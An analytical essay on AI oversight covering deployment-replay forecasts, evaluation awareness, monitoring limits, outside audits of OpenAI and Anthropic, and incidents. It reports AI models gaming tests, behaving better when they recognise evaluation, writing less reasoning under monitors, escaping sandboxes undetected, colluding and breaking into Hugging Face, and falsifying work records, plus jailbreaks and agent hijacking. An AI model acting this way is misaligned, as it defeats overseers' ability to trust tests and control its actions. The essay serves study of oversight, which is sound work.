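Both methods need test questions that resemble real ones, and past use is the obvious source. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. The researchers used the rates in these replies as their forecast, and measured the same things in real use after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

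For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcome, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across the releases, the replays correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases where the frequency of a comparable kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct in 7 of 13.

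A much simpler method, which assumes that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one, did better than that test. The replays did not beat it over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4. The replays were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed substantially, which are the ones a regulator would care about, but nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

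The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues used the replays to predict 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, but they made the estimate after the fact, and the next release will be a better test of it.

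The replays were more useful for discovering calculator hacking than for measuring how often it happened. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective check found that an automated search of the replays would have revealed it before release. Conventional tests are poorly suited to discovering new misbehaviour, because someone has to think of it before writing a test for it. However, this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

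Agents are harder to replay, since an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second model imitate the tools, using coding sessions by its own staff. When this second model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, about what guessing would give. A company could use this method to assess a model before internal deployment, where most current rules are weakest.

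Outsiders can run a rougher version on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data, which is surprisingly good for such old conversations.

Replays, like any other test based on a sample, can miss rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replays. Old conversations also can't show how people will use an ability the old model didn't have.

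### When models recognise a test

Another advantage of the replays is that models seldom recognise them as tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5 percent of real conversations and about 5 percent of replays as evaluations, compared with 99 to 100 percent of conventional tests. Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. It matters because a model that recognises a test may act differently than it would in use.

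Recent models very often consider whether they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, covers the institute's tests of models before release. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

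A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for cases in which this suspicion affected what the model did, using tools that examine a model's internal activity as well as its words. Recognition of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), who quotes these figures from the system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the card gives little information about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because readers can't correct for an error without knowing its direction. Counting only the cases in which a model writes that it may be being tested would not help either, since Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did not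 always put its awareness into words.

Researchers can measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by changing whether the model believes it is being tested. Anthropic did this with some earlier models by suppressing internal signs that they recognised a test. Mythos Preview then behaved slightly worse, and deception rose more in Claude Opus 4.7 than it had in previous models.

An easier version is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming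 task with exploitable flaws, though it had almost never cheated in most of the environments built to catch cheating. The results from those environments alone would have made the model look more honest than it was.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found an error in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how agents respond to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose of the test moved its score substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might, for example,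 push past a warning it would respect in real work. The sentence that peralice added also hinted at what the test measured, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a simulation. During AISI's cyber tests in summer 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model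 appears to think nothing is real.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they were better trained or recognised that they were being tested.

A pass is weaker evidence of safety if models can recognise the test. Suppose one new model in ten has a serious harmful tendency, and a test catches 90 percent of those models without ever failing a good one. A model that passes then has about a 1 percent chance of having the tendency. If most of the bad models recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 10 percent of them, the chance after a pass is about 9 percent. The regulator has learned almost nothing from the pass, though the test report would look the same. Nobody has shown that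 the effect is this large in current models, but developers have not yet measured it well enough to rule that out.

One partial remedy is to look only at runs in which the model showed no suspicion. But if it is suspicious in 96 percent of runs, a test of 50 runs leaves only two, and even in those it may have been suspicious without showing it.

### What monitoring catches, and what it misses

Monitoring after release examines real use, so it doesn't depend on test questions resembling real ones. If a model fails 0.003 percent of the time, a test of 10,000 trials would find no failures about three times in four, yet 100 million conversations a day would produce about 3,000 failures. Monitoring can also detect effects that depend on how people respond over time, such as the excessive flattery that OpenAI dealt with only after it had released an update to GPT-4o. Monitoring inside a company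 can reveal what a review missed, as it did with Mythos Preview.

In monitoring, one model usually reads another's actions, and often its written reasoning, so that it can raise an alarm or block a step. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that this can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies nobody approved, but warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

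One limit is the number of false alarms. If 30,000 of 100 million daily conversations go wrong, a monitor that catches 90 percent finds 27,000. If it also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it adds about 100,000 false alarms, so only about a fifth of its alerts are real. Checking every alert for five minutes would take more than 1,300 people working full-time. A company therefore has to check a sample, or raise the threshold for an alert and miss more of the conversations that go wrong.

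Monitors also depend on models writing out their reasoning, which is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in AISI's tests could manage only problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know that a monitor is reading it.

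AISI also measured how often models could escape a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment, without setting off a monitor that checked only their actions. In the sandbox with the weakest protections, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so about 16 percent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off, so the figure measures what the model can do and doesn't predict how it would behave for customers. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

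*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how audits before release, monitoring in use and investigation after an incident might become harder. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

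A company can't monitor every use of its models. It sees only what happens on its own systems, so it can't watch copies of a model whose weights it has published. If someone asks ten innocent-looking questions and combines the answers elsewhere, the company may find nothing to flag.

### Which risks each method can find

| Risk | Tests before release | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|
| An ability that criminals could exploit | Can show that it exists, but not that it doesn't | Can catch attempts to use it, if the company runs the model |
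| Common misbehaviour | Good, especially with replayed conversations | Good |
| A recognisable failure once in a million conversations | Rough forecasts only | Good, if some failures are tolerable |
| Harm from new uses or from long contact with users | Poor | Good, but slow |
| A single catastrophe | Can find the abilities it would require | Too late, unless the monitor blocks the action |
| Bad behaviour only when the model thinks nobody is watching | Poor if the model recognises tests | Poor if the model expects a monitor |

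Tests before release are most valuable for dangerous abilities, even though a score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. If officials can establish that a model is able to help build a weapon, they don't need to know how often it would. They need to know about the ability before release, because the first case may be catastrophic. Common faults need less testing before release, because a developer that has kept control of the weights can measure and correct them within days of a limited launch.

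The last row of the table is the most worrying because adding a monitor to a test helps much less when the same trait defeats both. Tools that examine a model's internal activity might help, as they did in finding unspoken awareness in Anthropic's models, but someone who knows what a dangerous intention looks like in that activity still has to interpret the results.

For the other risks, regulators could ask developers to go further than OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. Developers would state before release how often they expect each kind of misbehaviour, then publish the rate that users encountered. Williams and colleagues suggest putting both figures in system cards. After several releases, an official would know how far to trust a company's forecasts without having to judge its methods from scratch. A company could look accurate by forecasting only the easy categories, so the regulator would have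 to choose some of the categories.

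## What outside testers and auditors have been able to find

Comparing a company's forecasts with later results helps only if both are accurate, and the company usually produces both. An outsider can check them, but people use "audit" to mean several different kinds of work.

Testing a model means running it to find out what it can do or how it behaves. A compliance review compares what a company did with what it promised in its own policy. If the policy requires a test for biological risks before staff start using a model, the reviewer needs the dated test record and the date staff got access, and may never run the model. An organisational audit examines how the company makes decisions, including who can stop a release and what happens to employees who object.

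A company can do well on one kind of review and badly on another. Suppose a new model is harmless, but the safety team ran the required test a week after staff had started using it, and the only manager who could have delayed the launch stood to earn a bonus from it. A tester would find nothing wrong with the model, a compliance reviewer would find the late test, and an organisational auditor would find the manager's bonus. A compliance reviewer may also find that a company fully complies with a policy that requires very little.

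### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes access to a model's answers ("black-box"), to its internal workings ("white-box") and to information about how the company built and deployed it ("outside-the-box"). The last row of the table below adds interviews with staff.

| Access | What an outsider can do | What it can establish | What stays hidden |
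|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Send requests and read the replies | That a model can do something, or that its safeguards fail | Abilities the tester failed to draw out; why the model behaves as it does |
| Internal workings | Retrain the model, search for attacks mathematically, examine its internal activity | Whether refusals conceal an ability; signs that the model recognises a test | What the company knew, and which other models it has |
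| Staff, records and training data | Compare claims with logs, read unpublished results, question engineers | Whether a published account is complete; whether the company followed its policy | Anything the company did not record or does not hand over |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model, carries less risk than stronger access, and lets an auditor try situations that have not come up yet. These are good reasons to require it, even if it isn't sufficient. But the paper also describes black-box results as guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice, which is hard to maintain now that models so often recognise tests.

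One weakness of records is that the company wrote them. An auditor who reads only a summary of test results is checking one company document against another. Asking for the original logs of a few randomly chosen results is better.

Several proposals would grade audits, because "independently tested" can now describe anything from ten days of using a chatbot to a year of work inside the company. In 2025, Aidan Homewood and colleagues set out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of a compliance review. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, defines three levels of access for testers, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. It treats the time testers are given separately.

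In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from an audit of limited length to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They recommended the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The levels describe how thorough an audit is, and a dangerous model could receive a thorough audit, so a regulator would still have to read the findings.

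### Tests by the British and American institutes

Government institutes have mostly tested models, with the developers' consent. In autumn 2024, the British and American institutes ran their first joint pre-release test, on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. The American team found that publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) routinely defeated the model's built-in safeguards. The institutes warned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

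What outside testers find can depend heavily on how much time they have. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its latest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous abilities had been discovered only two months into testing.

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI, the testers found two security flaws that seemed useless to an attacker on their own. In about half of attempts, though, an attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over the computer it was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

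Britain's AISI examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse that same summer. OpenAI gave it prototype safeguards, versions of the models that did not refuse requests, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. At Anthropic, government testers found a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of request, and the company redesigned part of its filter system in response.

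These cases are good evidence that outside testers find faults a developer has missed, but much weaker evidence of how often testing makes a model safe. Most of the details come from the companies, which have a strong incentive to publicise the faults they fixed. Nobody outside a company knows how many findings it rejected or left for later.

The American centre didn't need DeepSeek's consent to test its models because the Chinese company publishes their weights. In September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. An American agency has an interest in the result of such a comparison, but other researchers can download the same weights and repeat much of the work. The centre couldn't learn from these tests what DeepSeek knew before release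 or which models it was using internally.

Outside testing also carries risks of its own, as AISI discovered when Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations during its cyber tests.

### From testing models to reviewing companies

METR began by testing models and has gradually started to examine company records as well. In 2025, it had about four weeks with GPT-5 before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that METR also had access to the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose and revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. In exchange for the sensitive information, OpenAI required METR to get the company's approval before publishing.

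METR then started reviewing companies' own arguments about risk. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report in which Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by its models very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again using an unredacted copy.

A review published that May was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey of staff who used them. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR judged the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research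 in any key field. Someone who read only the company's report could have questioned the sample but could not have found the miscounted answer.

METR has also examined safeguards inside companies. According to its publications list, one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI for three weeks, with similar results. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

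### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Anthropic showed METR an unusual range of records. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each, test scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw figures on headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR learned when each unreleased model became available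 to most employees, so it could place those models on the same timeline as public ones. METR saw these records but neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, which is almost the opposite of what a government tester usually gets. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data.

METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before:

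acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which means Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were too low, or because its models are less tuned to standard tests than its rivals' are.

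The internal models made a difference. Mowshowitz notes that a previous estimate had been about 1.7, and that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress was steady apart from one jump with Mythos.

Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), mentions disagreements within METR's team.

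METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, with other factors mattering more in late 2025. If the rate has doubled and AI explains 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

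### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its rivals. METR could still state its overall conclusions, say that it had relied on redacted evidence, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

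Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If rivals learned how it had sped up its research, they might speed up theirs, which would worsen the problem METR was studying. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, had to rely on the public version. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this version omits, among other things, the team's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

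Redactions on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that nothing redacted had been important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted. A government could also read material withheld from the public, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the full version.

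Anthropic also limited the inquiry by dropping, midway through, a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. METR disclosed the change, as well as the fact that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

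### The August risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa explains that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

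METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is a less serious charge than saying the report was false, since a central estimate just under two is consistent with what Anthropic published. Neither a black-box test nor a careful reading of the public report could have uncovered this kind of problem.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold close to that number. According to Cotra, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning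 threshold. Cotra interpreted the November assessment to mean that Anthropic had crossed it. Five days after METR published, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The review came out on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after the date the risk report covered. METR's time horizon doubles in about that time.

Anthropic has since promised METR access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced this in October, also names the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes six METR researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication and can redact only categories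 of material fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged documents and model architectures. That is narrower than the right to redact anything non-public, though Anthropic could still remove a lot by reading "architectures" broadly. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

### California's verifiers and auditors

Anthropic chose to give METR access, and another developer could refuse. California's two 2026 laws on outside checks begin to establish a profession of independent assessors, whose checks the state could later require. The Governor of California's office describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

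The two laws address different weaknesses. Without a register, a company that wants a favourable report could hire anyone willing to call themselves an auditor, and the state would have no list to remove them from. But a registered auditor reviewing compliance with SB 53 would mainly check whether a company kept its own promises. A verification organisation can assess whether the model is safe, but there is no agreed standard for judging that.

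Neither law requires frontier developers to submit to a check, but the recommendations Governor Newsom published in November would. AB 1's embedded evaluators would be one way to carry them out. Gillian Hadfield, who with Jack Clark had earlier proposed licensed private regulators, was one of the expert advisers on the recommendations. Singer and colleagues also think California will need a stronger system of evaluators before it can verify what companies disclose.

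### Who chooses, who pays and who is liable

An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on these questions. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports that a plant met the limit fell by about 80 percent, and the plants cut their pollution.

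A state could copy this by collecting fees from developers and assigning evaluators itself. Measurements of AI models would be harder to repeat than measurements of chimney smoke, which anyone with the right instrument can take again. Two competent teams may get different results from the same model because they used different prompts.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from the companies it assesses. It relies on donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But companies give it free use of their models and, above all, access. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.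 METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees and that it shares a building with some of them.

The criticism about authority is hard to answer. But a week after its access ended, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, METR published a finding that the company had understated its progress. This is some evidence that METR is independent in practice, though it is only weak evidence of how METR would behave if a harsher finding put all its access at risk. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

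Liability is less settled. If an evaluator carelessly approves a dangerous model, victims might want to sue it, but it would have far too little money to pay for a major disaster, which is an extreme case of Shavell's problem of limited assets. Even $71 million would cover less than 1 percent of a $10 billion loss. Making evaluators fully liable could also drive them out of the business. Another danger is that a clean audit shields the developer from liability. Early versions of SB 813 would have given developers with a certificate some protection against injury lawsuits. That protection would encourage companies to seek audits, but it would also give them less reason to be careful about anything the auditor had missed. Limiting the protection to risks the auditor examined, and withdrawing it if the company withheld information, would reduce this problem.

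Finding enough qualified people may be the biggest constraint. METR used about two and a half full-time staff to study one question at one company. Doing the same continuously at a dozen developers would take about 30 people, not counting those needed to study biological risks or computer security. The existing experts also move between the organizations involved. Among the contributors to the study by Singer and colleagues, one now works for the California agency that receives AI companies' reports, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI.

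### Nuclear plants, banks and aircraft

Other industries have let outsiders, or employees acting for the government, inspect complex companies for decades.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspectors | Can the company refuse access? | Can the authority behind them stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | Government | No | Yes |
| Examiners at large US banks | Government | No | Yes |
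| Boeing staff certifying aircraft | Boeing, under government supervision | No | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites the organisation | Yes | No |

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision. The comparison holds for desks and laptops but not for legal powers.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. They can go almost anywhere without notice, and plant staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector is coming. Their presence did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had corroded through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. Inspectors had known about acid deposits but had not understood what they meant. An evaluator working inside an AI company could just as easily see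 an odd result in a log and fail to recognize its significance, especially when nobody has yet seen the kind of failure it points to.

Bank examiners have sometimes found problems but failed to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. This suggests that each serious finding at an AI company should come with a deadline and a predetermined consequence for missing it. METR can publish findings, but it can't impose deadlines or consequences.

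The aircraft case is the most worrying precedent for AI because the government delegated the work to the company for its expertise, and it might do the same with AI. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. During development, Boeing gave a flight-control program called MCAS far more power to push the aircraft's nose down, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The program contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A congressional investigation also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents who did this certification work said they had felt undue pressure. Congress later required the FAA to approve the individuals who do such work.

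Managers at an AI company would not set independent evaluators' pay, as Boeing managers did for those reviewing Boeing's work, so one cause of that failure would be absent. The unreported change to MCAS is a closer parallel, because an AI developer can alter a model's weights, tools or filters after an evaluation, and whoever approved the earlier version may never find out. Evaluators therefore need a right to be told about changes, and enough technical access to detect those the company considers too small to report.

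Other parts of these systems would be difficult to copy. Nuclear inspectors and aircraft certifiers work from detailed standards developed over decades from accidents and near-misses, while AI evaluators often have to devise a standard as they go. Inspectors can also spend years learning how a reactor works because it changes slowly, but evaluators may have to understand a new model every two or three months. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, whereas the condition of a reactor doesn't depend on whether an inspector is present.

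## What recent incidents show about each approach

How much oversight can achieve after an AI model does damage depends a lot on who finds out first. A developer can stop the model if it notices early, but a regulator that hears about the damage months later can only investigate. Two of the four cases below arose while companies were testing models or using them internally, and the other two involved products already in public use.

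### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The models ran as agents in an enclosed environment, with the usual safeguards off so that OpenAI could measure their full ability. Some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, looking for a way to pass the test.

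OpenAI gave most of the dates up to 21 July in a technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to get around its internet block and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team sees it happening |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service; tests resume on 7 July |
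| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to link the break-in to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 4 August | A group of state attorneys general writes to OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports |
| 30 September | California's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI |
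| 16 November | California sues |

OpenAI's staff first saw agents on the internet 46 days before the attack, and the June alert came 14 days before it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand that the agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered. The people at the company who had the relevant facts were not the ones who could have drawn the right conclusion and stopped the tests.

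Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the breach before OpenAI, the developer, did. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI learned of the hacking only well after the threat was over and the FBI had heard about it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

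Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity led to the July break-in. But in both months the agents used credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, so a warning in May would have given Hugging Face a reason to search for other exposed credentials.

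### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI invited METR to study how the agents had behaved, and three researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

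Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They had worked out how to produce an answer that looked correct, but wrongly believed the grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. They also studied how to falsify their records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records it examined.

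OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May sighting. The inquiry also didn't cover the company's own investigation or planned fixes. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free during the inquiry. METR admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

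METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This access would help explain why staff let the test continue in June, which OpenAI has described only in outline.

### What oversight at release would have caught

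Oversight tied to release would have caught very little of the Hugging Face breach. The model that did most of the damage was never meant to be sold, so the EU's duty to report serious incidents may not have applied to it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out.

Testing the public product could even have been falsely reassuring. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. The danger came from a configuration that only OpenAI's staff used. Training was also part of the cause, because it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. An overseer with access to training records could in principle have found that before there was a product to test.

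California's SB 53 covers internal use, but state officials think it did not require a report of the hack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The only reporting category that might have applied was the one for models that deceive their developer.

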